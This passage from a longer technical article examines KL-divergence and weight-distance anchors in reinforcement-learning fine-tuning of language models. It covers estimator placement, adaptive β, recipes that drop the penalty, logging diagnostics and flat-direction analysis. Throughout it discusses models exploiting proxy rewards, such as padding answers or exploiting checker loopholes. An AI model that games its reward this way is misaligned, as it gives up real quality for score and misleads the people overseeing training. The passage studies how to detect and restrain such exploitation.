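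With the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), as the penalty, the optimum is β · π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their relative odds from the reference model. But the 1% answer with a reward advantage of 5 rises to 61%, 80% and 90% at β = 2, 1 and 0.5, compared with 11%, 60% and 99.6% under KL(π‖π₀). The forward KL penalizes a rare response less for becoming common, and penalizes the loss of old responses more. Exploits are often responses the reference model rarely gave, which is an argument for the usual choice of KL(π‖π₀).

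### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample. With ρ = π₀(y)/π(y), the three common estimators are

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

When the summariser went from 50% long summaries to 80%, the true divergence was 0.193 nats. k1 is 0.47 for a long summary and −0.92 for a short one, while k3 is 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.193 over the model's output, but k3's values vary about a third as much. k2 is biased, with an average of 0.172. k3 looks like the best measure here of how far the model has moved.

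But an anchor acts through its gradient, and a good estimate of the divergence can have a useless gradient. A program can subtract the estimate from each response's reward as a fixed number, as is usual with PPO, the standard algorithm in early work on human feedback, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Differentiating the estimate misses half of the effect of changing the weights, because the change also affects which responses the model samples.

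Three papers work out the consequences for training on fresh samples: *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025), *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The table combines their results, treating each response as a single choice.

| Estimator and place | What the average gradient reduces | Behaviour in training |
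|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀), as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | No anchor, and sometimes unstable |
| k2 in the loss | KL(π‖π₀), as intended | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | Neither divergence reliably | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π₀‖π) | Stable |

When the k1 estimate of KL is a term in the loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the reference model and averages to zero. The logged KL curve could look sensible throughout the run even though the term isn't anchoring the model to the reference.

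The summariser shows how k3 in the reward can go wrong. When 80% of its summaries are long, the program subtracts 0.10β from the reward of each long summary and 0.58β from that of each short one. The model has already moved too far toward long summaries, and the larger penalty on short ones pushes it further.

With k3 in the loss, the pull on a response levels off as the response becomes more likely. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely as it was, the correct gradient has a coefficient of log 1,000, or 6.9, while k3's coefficient is 0.999. The k3 penalty therefore only weakly restrains the kind of response an exploit produces.

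How much this matters depends on how far the model moves from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for a given divergence. They attribute this to the small divergence, since the two directions of KL are nearly equal close to the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the initial divergence was large and k3 in the loss made little progress.

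Shah and colleagues found a clearer difference on held-out tests. With β = 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward did better than one trained with k3 in the loss, in relative terms by 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Liu and colleagues found that k2 in the loss kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model closer to its reference than k3 did. These experiments measured accuracy or divergence, so they show which implementation anchors the model properly, but not how much exploitation each one prevents.

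Many large runs save time by generating responses with slightly outdated weights. None of the placements in the table then gives an exactly correct gradient for the whole response. Liu and colleagues recommend reweighting each sample by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it. PPO does this automatically for a penalty inside the reward, but programs with the penalty in the loss commonly leave out the reweighting. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy gradient estimate, which averages over possible next tokens where possible instead of relying only on the sampled token.

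### Nats per token and nats per response

Because divergence adds up over tokens, 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Ten nats is enough to make a response that had a 1 in 22,000 probability nearly certain. A dashboard's per-token average can therefore make a large change look negligible.

The penalty also depends on whether the program sums the divergence over tokens or averages it. Summing penalizes a longer response more at the same divergence per token. Averaging divides the penalty on a 1,000-token response by 1,000, so β has to be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect. Someone comparing two values of β needs to know which convention each program uses.

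An early token can steer the model into text that the reference model would hardly ever write. Tang and Munos show that adding up separate per-token losses ignores this effect, because each loss adjusts only its own token and treats the preceding text as fixed. In their imitation experiment, gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

Some tokens may need a weaker anchor than others. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers one digit longer than it had seen. Success depended on a few tokens where the reference model was unsure and usually wrong. When they scaled the penalty at each token by the reference model's certainty, the trained model learned to get those tokens right and kept doing so, whereas under the ordinary penalty it often returned to its earlier errors. This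 scaling would also weaken the anchor against an exploit that begins where the reference model is unsure, but their task could not test for that.

### Which prompts the anchor covers

The penalty is an average over the training prompts and the responses sampled for them. On any other prompt, the anchor constrains the model only indirectly, through the weights that all prompts share. Even within the training set, rare prompts have little influence on the average. If the model changes by 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000, the average rises by 0.002 nats.

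Adding prompts on which the program computes only the penalty widens coverage, but the model then has to generate responses to those prompts too. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a related method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. To recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks, OpenAI added a term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. This term protects against forgetting on a broad range of text, but it doesn't measure what the model does when it writes its own responses.

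### A fixed β or a target KL

With a fixed β, the price of divergence stays constant and the amount depends on the reward. The first work to fine-tune language models from human preferences did the opposite. It chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each update:

e = (measured KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured value of 15, e would be 0.5 but is limited to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double, and a sudden exploit could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Lambert notes that the controller brings runs with different random seeds to the same KL, which makes them easier to compare, but that practitioners have since returned to small fixed values of β or dropped the penalty.

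A controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which encourages the model to diverge up to the target even if there is nothing useful left to learn. The target doesn't determine how the model changes within that limit, and if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a small divergence can greatly increase the proxy reward without a matching real improvement.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman suggests choosing a target rate of correct answers and deriving β from it. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds times exp(1/β). If the reference model is right 30% of the time and the target is 90%, then β = 1/(log 9 − log(3/7)), or about 0.33. A target of 99% gives 0.18. At β = 0.001, the optimal model is almost always correct, so the anchor barely limits the score and affects only the choice among correct answers. Answers that exploit a loophole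 in the checker also count as correct.

### What the reference model costs

The reference model takes as much memory as the frozen copy for L2-SP, but the program also has to run it on every sampled response. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per weight, training on it takes six, and scoring it with the reference model takes another two, so the reference model adds about 25% more arithmetic. It usually adds less than 25% to the running time, because it can score all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. With LoRA, the program can switch off the trained addition and again use the frozen original weights as the reference.

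KL(π‖π₀) requires scoring new responses throughout training. A penalty that averages over the reference model's responses can use a fixed set, scored once in advance. Li et al. (2026) use this approach in *The Choice of Divergence*, sampling only from the initial model and keeping no reference model running. They report better accuracy on mathematics and database queries, and less forgetting.

### Who still uses the penalty

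Several recent recipes with rule-based rewards have no reference penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale training on checked answers, leaves it out of the objective. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long chains of reasoning, also omits it. Liu and colleagues say that recipes like DAPO drop the penalty to improve performance. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

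Lambert gives two broader reasons. The first is that checked answers are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores. The second is that in long tasks with many steps, the urgent problem is the mismatch between the model that generates the responses and the one that training updates, not distance from the starting point. Newer recipes therefore limit how far the model can move from the version that generated the samples. DAPO keeps such a limit, but it is not an anchor, because the version it measures from changes as the model is trained. If each update raises a token's probability by a fifth, 25 updates take it from 1% to 95%.

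Other recipes keep the penalty. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), REINFORCE++ subtracts a per-token KL penalty from the reward, and an earlier Kimi recipe from 2025 used k2. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, also uses k2 and periodically resets the reference. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the penalty prevents overfitting and keeps such runs stable. In Shah and colleagues' runs on outdated samples, training was unstable without a penalty, and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it. But in their runs on fresh samples, a lower β gave higher accuracy.

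In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang et al. (2026) correct the KL penalty and update its reference model during training. They report scores up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on AIME, a mathematics competition. They also change how the algorithm reweights and clips its samples, so the gain may not come from the KL penalty.

Most of these arguments are about speed, accuracy and stability. Only Lambert's point about checked answers directly concerns exploitation, and its strength depends on the checker. A rule that compares a final number with the known answer leaves little room for error, but it doesn't check the reasoning. A test suite or a language model acting as judge leaves more room for error. A team that drops the penalty because another team did so successfully is assuming that its own reward is as hard to exploit as the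 other team's.

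## Measuring change: why a small weight distance can hide a large behavioural one

A team can measure how far the model moves even without an anchor, and needs to if it keeps one, to check that the anchor is working. Weight distance and KL divergence often lead to different conclusions about how far the model has moved.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate for the next token. Adding x to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by eˣ. Suppose that one logit is the sum of 4,096 products, each a weight times an activation (a number that earlier layers compute from the text so far), and that every activation is +1 or −1. Fine-tuning moves each weight up or down by 0.001. The weight distance is 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064 whichever way each weight moves, but the effect on the logit depends on how many of the changes have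 the same sign as their activations.

| | Signs match the activations | Signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Typical shift in the logit | 4.1 | 0.064 |
| New probability of a token that started at 1% | 38% | 0.94% or 1.07% |
| KL divergence from the start (nats) | 1.08 | 0.00002 |

When the signs match, all 4,096 contributions add up. When they are random, most of them cancel.

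Training tends to produce matching signs. The gradient of the logit with respect to each weight is the activation that weight multiplies, so a step that raises the logit changes each weight in the same direction as the sign of its activation. With Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 steps would produce the "signs match" column if no gradient ever changed sign. In practice, the steps partly cancel because activations differ between prompts.

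The match also holds only for prompts with activations similar to those in training. On a prompt with unrelated activations, the same weight change shifts the logit by about 0.064, so a test on such prompts would miss the large behavioural change.

For matching signs, the Fisher approximation, ½ΔᵀFΔ, gives 0.08 nats, about a thirteenth of the true divergence. The estimate is too low because F is calculated where the token's probability is 1%, and that probability becomes much more sensitive to weight changes as it rises.

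Changing every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 0.001 gives a distance of 4.1. The largest singular value of the change, called the spectral norm, is the most that the change can stretch any input. It is also 4.1 if the changes all line up with one pattern of inputs and one pattern of outputs, but only about 0.13 if their signs are random. The spectral norm therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same weight distance, though it doesn't show whether real prompts contain that input pattern.

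### When one weight is enough

Changing just one or two weights can ruin some language models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag set one weight of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B to zero. Accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 13 to 47,951. These weights produce very large activations that the rest of the network relies on.

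No weight in OLMo-1B is larger than about 0.83, so zeroing two of them moves the model a distance of at most 1.2. Changing all 1.28 billion weights by about 0.00003 each would move it the same distance.

Gradient training can do similar damage. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of these sensitive weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised it to 64%, though they ran that comparison only once.

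Such weights have not been found in every model. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so size alone does not identify the sensitive ones. An ordinary fine-tuning run is also unlikely to zero a critical weight. The result is best read as showing how widely sensitivity can vary within one model.

Limiting the number of trainable parameters doesn't reliably limit behavioural change either. Subramanian and colleagues cite Morris and others, who improved a model's reasoning by training as few as 13 parameters, arranged so that they adjust whole layers together.

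### Flipped choices and longer answers

A small shift in output probabilities can also change behaviour a lot. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest logit, and the top two logits are 2.00 and 1.95. Adding 0.064 to the second makes the model always pick that token instead. If those are the only two likely tokens, the divergence between the old and new distributions is only about 0.0005 nats. A model that sampled its tokens would pick the second one only 1.6 percentage points more often.

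Small shifts compound over a long response. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of ending its answer at each token, which gives an average length of 500 tokens. Lowering that chance to 0.1% doubles the average length. This takes a shift of 0.69 in one logit and adds about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence per token, or 0.31 nats over the whole response. A model can therefore exploit a proxy that favours length with only a small change to its token probabilities.

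An average score can hide a reversal in a specific behaviour. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed parts of GPT-2, a small early language model, and tested it on sentences whose correct continuation is one of two names. After losing 30% of its neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, the model picked the correct name only 17.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet its perplexity, an average measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 74.6, compared with 140.1 for a version that had lost randomly chosen attention heads. By that measure, the model with the reversed preference looked less damaged.

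### Large moves that change nothing

Weight distance can also exaggerate a behavioural change. If a neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change its contribution to the network. But if both sets of weights started with a norm of 1, the weight distance is 9.0, more than six times the original combined norm of 1.4.

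In LoRA, too, multiplying one factor by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves their product ABᵀ unchanged, so anyone measuring how far a run has moved should measure the product rather than the factors.

The neurons in a layer also have no fixed order. Shuffling them together with their connections leaves every output identical, but moves the layer's weights by about 141% of their norm if the neurons' weights are unrelated to each other. Shiromani's reinforcement learning stages moved whole models by 0.05% to 0.15%. L2-SP penalises the squared distance, so its penalty for a harmless shuffle would be around a million times its penalty for a typical reinforcement learning update to the same layer.

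Training can change a model's weights a lot with little effect on its outputs. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, followed Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, late in pretraining. The squared weight distance from a chosen checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of further steps. The KL divergence from that checkpoint grew much more slowly, as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on model size. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many steps would multiply the divergence by only 1.6.

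Kishino and colleagues suggest that many weight settings produce nearly the same outputs, though they call this analysis preliminary. They also measured outputs on one fixed collection of texts, which might not reveal changes in other kinds of behaviour. Because outputs are much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, a change that barely affects the reward can incur a small penalty under one anchor and a large one under the other.

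### An early comparison in image classifiers

In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tested whether weight distance could be used to measure functional change. They trained image classifiers and measured function distance as the root-mean-square difference between two networks' output probabilities on the same images. Networks with different random starting weights began far apart in weight space and moved further apart, but their outputs started almost the same and at first changed along nearly the same path.

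Early in training, a given weight distance produced a larger change in function. The ratio of function change to weight change then fell, and settled at about the time the error on test images stopped improving. Between successive epochs (full passes through the training data), the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so an epoch with more weight movement often changed the function less. When both distances were measured from the starting point, their relationship was positive and cleaner, but its slope also changed during training.

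They then used function distance as an anchor. A network learned eight scrambled-digit tasks in turn, the kind of test that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used for elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The new method stored 1,024 earlier examples with the network's original outputs and penalised any change in those outputs. It preserved performance on the first task better than either EWC or retraining on the same stored examples.

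The output anchor proposed by Benjamin and colleagues did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, a weight penalty that holds each weight more firmly the more it contributed to earlier learning. Their comparison with EWC also gave the output anchor some advantage, because they tuned its penalty strength but used the published setting for EWC. The results therefore do not show that output anchors are generally better than weight anchors.

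### Which measure predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared several measures of change. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

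To find out why, they built a version of the experiment small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on two tasks, classifying clothing and labelling handwritten digits. On the digit task, any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Varying the learning rate and checkpoint gave about 500 results for each fine-tuning method.

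For each measure of change, a quadratic curve was fitted to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
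| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |

KL divergence clearly did best, but the L2 distance between outputs, which is close to what Benjamin and colleagues had used, did no better than the Fisher-weighted distance between weights. The comparison did not include the plain Euclidean distance that L2-SP penalises.

The digit task suggests a reason for forward KL's small lead. The network starts out giving each of the five correct labels a probability of about 20%. If fine-tuning concentrates the probability on one label, reverse KL cannot exceed log 5, or about 1.6 nats, but forward KL keeps growing as the probabilities of the other four approach zero. With 99% on one label, reverse KL is about 1.5 nats and forward KL is about 3.2.

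Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an experiment that provides more than correlational evidence. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest in KL to the original network's output. Supervised training on labels from that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so choosing labels for low divergence was enough to reduce forgetting in this task.

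For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They have no explanation for why divergence on the new task should predict losses on old ones.

### Why the Fisher-weighted distance did poorly

The score of 0.58 is surprising because the Fisher-weighted distance should approximate KL divergence for small weight changes. Shenfeld and colleagues also computed the Fisher information on inputs from the old task, where the forgetting happened, and this should have raised the score.

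One likely reason is that the changes were too large for the formula to be accurate. Where a network gives a clothing label 99% probability, the Fisher information is very small, but a large change in the logits can still change the predicted label. The formula then underestimates the damage, as it did for the token whose probability rose from 1% to 38%.

If the distance used only the diagonal of the matrix, as EWC does, it would also leave out how weights act together. The resulting error could lower R² because its size varies with the direction of the weight change, whereas the fitted curve could absorb a constant underestimate. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Neither is an argument against measuring change on the old task, since an actual KL divergence on clothing images might have predicted forgetting very well.

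### Replies from larger models

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used several methods to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on documents containing new facts. They correlated the KL divergence on the training data with losses in mathematics and instruction following. For synthetic news articles, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55.

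Each correlation is calculated from only six runs, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the eight correlations meets that threshold. They are a reason not to assume that the small network's correlation of 0.96 carries over, but they are weak evidence that the true relationship is ever negative.

Their training runs raise a more practical doubt, because the output anchor, a KL penalty, prevented little of the forgetting. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on the news articles lowered its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. The score was 27.6% with the KL penalty and 43.5% with LoRA. But the model learned less of the new material with LoRA, scoring 35.6% on questions about it, compared with 40.1% with the KL penalty.

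*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across its models, methods and tasks. Reinforcement learning again produced less of both than supervised fine-tuning did. But the amount of forgetting that went with a given KL varied by task. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions reached a KL of only 3.0 but lost 14 percentage points on other tasks.

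Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of their comparisons. They attribute the limited forgetting to the training data instead, because reinforcement learning trains on responses that the current model has just written.

Theory also suggests that the data matter. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model with one old behaviour and one new one. The paper proves that minimising forward KL on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the probability of the old behaviour to zero, even if the model already represents both perfectly. Minimising reverse KL toward a target that includes both behaviours keeps the old one. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs and target distribution it refers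 to.

None of these studies measured exploitation, and either exploitation or forgetting can occur without the other. A summariser can learn to pad its summaries without getting worse at mathematics, and another model can genuinely improve at mathematics while getting worse at French. In the reinforcement learning runs of Shenfeld and colleagues, the reward checked correctness, so there was little or no gap between proxy and true reward to exploit. Their R² of 0.96 is evidence about which measure tracks forgetting, but it doesn't show which anchor prevents exploitation.

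### What to log during a run

Four measurements, recorded at the same checkpoints as the proxy reward, cover most of the possible mismatches between changes in weights, outputs and quality.

1. **Weight distance.** Record ‖δ‖/‖θ₀‖ for the whole model and for each matrix, along with the spectral norm of each matrix's change. Use the 32-bit master weights if they exist. The number of weights that changed is a poor substitute, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that their apparently sparse updates were a product of 16-bit rounding and disappeared in 32-bit training.
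2. **KL on training prompts.** Sample responses from the current model and score them with both models. Report the divergence per token and per response, and include the highest few per cent of prompts as well as the average.
3. **KL on unrelated prompts.** Keep a fixed set that training never uses, covering other subjects, formats and languages. Benjamin and colleagues needed only a few hundred images to estimate function distance to within a few per cent. Language-model responses vary more, so a team should check the standard error before settling on a number.
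4. **True reward on a sample.** Have people, a stronger judge or a reliable checker assess a random set of responses without seeing the proxy scores. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000, it is 1.6.

The third measurement takes less compute if the reference model writes its responses once and the current model only scores them at each checkpoint. However, this estimates KL(π₀‖π), which rises little when the model picks up new habits. Suppose the model starts using a phrase in 30% of its answers that the reference model would use once in a million. KL(π₀‖π) rises by only 0.36 nats, while KL(π‖π₀) rises by 3.5. Some fresh samples from the current model are therefore worth the extra compute.

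Scoring a fixed set of ordinary texts with both models and comparing the log-probabilities takes even less compute. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.89 between a distance calculated this way and the actual KL divergence for a Llama-2 model and its chat version. This is enough to detect a large change, but it doesn't test the text that the model itself generates.

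The measurements also need a baseline. Kishino and colleagues estimate that storing a model's weights in 8 bits changes its outputs by a median of 0.44 bits per byte of text, slightly more than the 0.40 they found for fine-tuning. If one program generates responses at low precision and another scores them at high precision, part of the logged divergence may come from the difference in precision rather than from training. Running the untrained model through the same pipeline shows how large that part is.

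The proxy reward is rising in every row of the table below. "Small" and "large" are relative to an earlier run on a similar task whose results people have checked.

| Weight distance | KL, training prompts | KL, unrelated prompts | True reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Small | Rising | A useful change confined to the task |
| Small | Large | Small | Flat or falling | Exploitation confined to the task |
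| Small | Large | Large | Rising or falling | A change that has spread beyond the task, so other abilities need testing |
| Large | Small | Small | Rising | Weight drift with little effect on the tested prompts |
| Small or large | Small | Large | Rising or falling | Behaviour is changing where the output anchor has no coverage |
| Small or large | Small | Small | Flat or falling | An exploit that needs little divergence, such as longer answers, or a large change on a few prompts |

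In the last case, the few per cent of prompts with the highest divergence are worth reading first. If nothing stands out, the responses whose proxy reward has risen most are worth reading next. For weight drift, a second set of unrelated prompts is a useful check, since the first may have missed the change.

The top two rows differ only in the true reward, so a team that logs weight distance and both divergences but never checks response quality cannot tell a successful run from an exploited one.

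## Working out which flat directions each anchor restrains

Each anchor lets training move further in some directions than in others. For small changes, a short calculation gives the distance in each direction. Most of its steps are standard, but the two-direction example below uses numbers invented for illustration.

### Where training stops

Take one direction in the space of weights and let x be the distance moved along it. Near the starting point, the proxy reward changes by gx − ½hx², where g is its slope and h says how quickly that slope falls. (A reward with a curvature of −2 has h = 2.) The weight anchor subtracts ½λx². The output anchor subtracts β times the KL divergence, which for a small move is ½fx². Here f is the sensitivity, the value of the Fisher information in this direction. Setting the overall slope to zero gives the stopping points:

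- weight anchor: x = g/(h + λ)
- output anchor: x = g/(h + βf)

An anchor makes little difference where its term is small compared with h. In a useful direction with h = 1, the model moves 9% of the way to the unanchored optimum under a weight anchor with λ = 10, regardless of the sensitivity. Under an output anchor with β = 0.141, it moves 7% of the way if f = 100 and 99.9% if f = 0.01.

In a flat direction h is zero, so only the anchor stops the optimiser, at g/λ for the weight anchor or g/(βf) for the output anchor. The slope g also depends on the sensitivity, so making f 10,000 times smaller doesn't let the model go 10,000 times further under the output anchor.

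### Why an insensitive direction cannot have a steep slope

The weights affect the expected proxy reward only by changing the probabilities of responses. Let s(y) be the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of response y changes with x. The slope g is then the average of r(y)s(y) over the model's responses. Because the probabilities always add up to one, s(y) averages to zero, and subtracting the mean reward r̄ changes nothing:

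g = average of (r(y) − r̄) · s(y).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of the first factor is σ, the standard deviation of the reward. That of the second is √f, because f is by definition the average of s(y)². So the slope is at most σ√f, and we can write

g = a√f, with a between −σ and σ.

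The number a is the reward gained per unit of output movement z = √f · x, and the divergence is ½z². The relevant σ is the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt, because the model cannot exploit the fact that one prompt earns higher rewards than another.

The short-or-long summariser illustrates the bound. It starts at 50% long summaries, where f = 0.25. If long summaries score 0.2 more than short ones, then σ = 0.1 and g = 0.05, so a = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Here a equals σ because the single weight controls everything the reward depends on. When several directions affect the outputs in unrelated ways, the squares of their a values add up to at most σ².

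Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a related bound in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, in which the gradient for a prompt shrinks with the two-thirds power of σ. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had almost no spread in reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to them. Adam did not help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's share. In an anchored run, such prompts add almost nothing to the reward gradient, but they widen an output anchor's coverage because it still measures change on them.

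Putting g = a√f into the stopping points for a flat direction gives

| | Weight movement, x | Output movement, z |
|---|---|---|
| Weight anchor | a√f/λ | af/λ |
| Output anchor | a/(β√f) | a/β |

Under the output anchor, z doesn't depend on sensitivity, and every flat direction changes the outputs in proportion to a, the reward it offers per unit of output change. Under the weight anchor, z grows in proportion to f, so the anchor restrains insensitive flat directions far more tightly than sensitive ones.

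### Two flat directions with the same budget

Suppose the proxy has two flat directions, with sensitivities 100 and 0.01, and that a = 0.1 in both, so their slopes are 1 and 0.01. With either λ = 10 or β = 0.141, training ends 0.5 nats from the reference model on the training prompts, so the two anchors look equally strict on a KL plot.

| | Weight anchor | Output anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight movement, sensitive direction | 0.1 | 0.071 |
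| Weight movement, insensitive direction | 0.001 | 7.07 |
| Divergence, sensitive direction (nats) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Divergence, insensitive direction (nats) | 0.000000005 | 0.25 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.100 | 0.141 |

The weight anchor spends practically the whole budget in the sensitive direction. The output anchor splits it evenly.

The output anchor also gets more proxy reward from the same divergence, in fact as much as possible. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no training method can raise the average reward by more than √(2σ² · KL) if the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If the reward is normally distributed and varies only along these two directions, σ² is 0.02 and the ceiling at 0.5 nats is 0.141. An output anchor should therefore reach a higher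 proxy reward at equal KL even when the gain comes from exploiting the proxy, so the higher reward is not evidence of better responses.

Sensitivities in real networks can differ by more than 10,000-fold. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the vast majority of Fisher eigenvalues (the sensitivities along the matrix's eigenvectors) are extremely small in typical networks. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports that an image classifier has as many large eigenvalues as classes, followed by thousands spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. If there were one flat direction for each factor of ten in sensitivity, all with equal a, the most sensitive would account for 99% of the divergence under a weight anchor, and the least sensitive would account for 90% of the squared weight distance under an output anchor.

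### What happens to the true reward

Now suppose one direction is harmful. Each unit of output movement lowers the true reward by 0.1 in that direction and raises it by 0.1 in the other, but the proxy reward is the same for both.

With the weight anchor, the true reward ends at −0.1 if the sensitive direction is the harmful one and at +0.1 if the insensitive direction is. With the output anchor, it ends at zero in both cases, because the outputs move equally in both directions and the two effects cancel.

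The weight anchor therefore relies on the proxy's errors lying in insensitive directions, and whether they do depends partly on how the network is parameterized. Rescaling a neuron by a factor of ten leaves the model's function and its reward unchanged, but can raise the sensitivity to the neuron's outgoing weights a hundredfold. It is only a guess, but a general habit such as writing longer answers, which affects every response, will usually correspond to a sensitive direction, and the weight anchor would then be a poor way to restrain length.

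The output anchor's zero comes only from the choice of slopes. Let b be the change in true reward per unit of output movement. Under the output anchor, the true reward changes by the sum of a·b over the directions, divided by β. That sum is the covariance between the two rewards across the reference model's responses, as far as the weights can express them. Under the weight anchor, the change is the sum of f·a·b divided by λ, so a single sensitive direction can outweigh all the others.

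*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which here is the reference model. The reward in the example doesn't qualify, because its covariance with the true reward is zero. Reducing the harm from −0.1 to −0.05 raises the correlation to 0.32, which meets the condition. With the output anchor, true reward then rises by 0.035 whichever direction is harmful. With the weight anchor, it still falls by 0.05 if the harmful direction is the sensitive one, and rises by 0.1 if it isn't.

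Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't rely on small moves. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations, and r for their correlation,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is another measure of divergence, about twice the KL for small moves. At 0.5 nats and r = 0.32, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.95 standard deviations before the theorem promises any improvement. In the softened example, it rises by 1.00 under the output anchor and by 0.71 under the weight anchor, so only the output anchor earns the guarantee.

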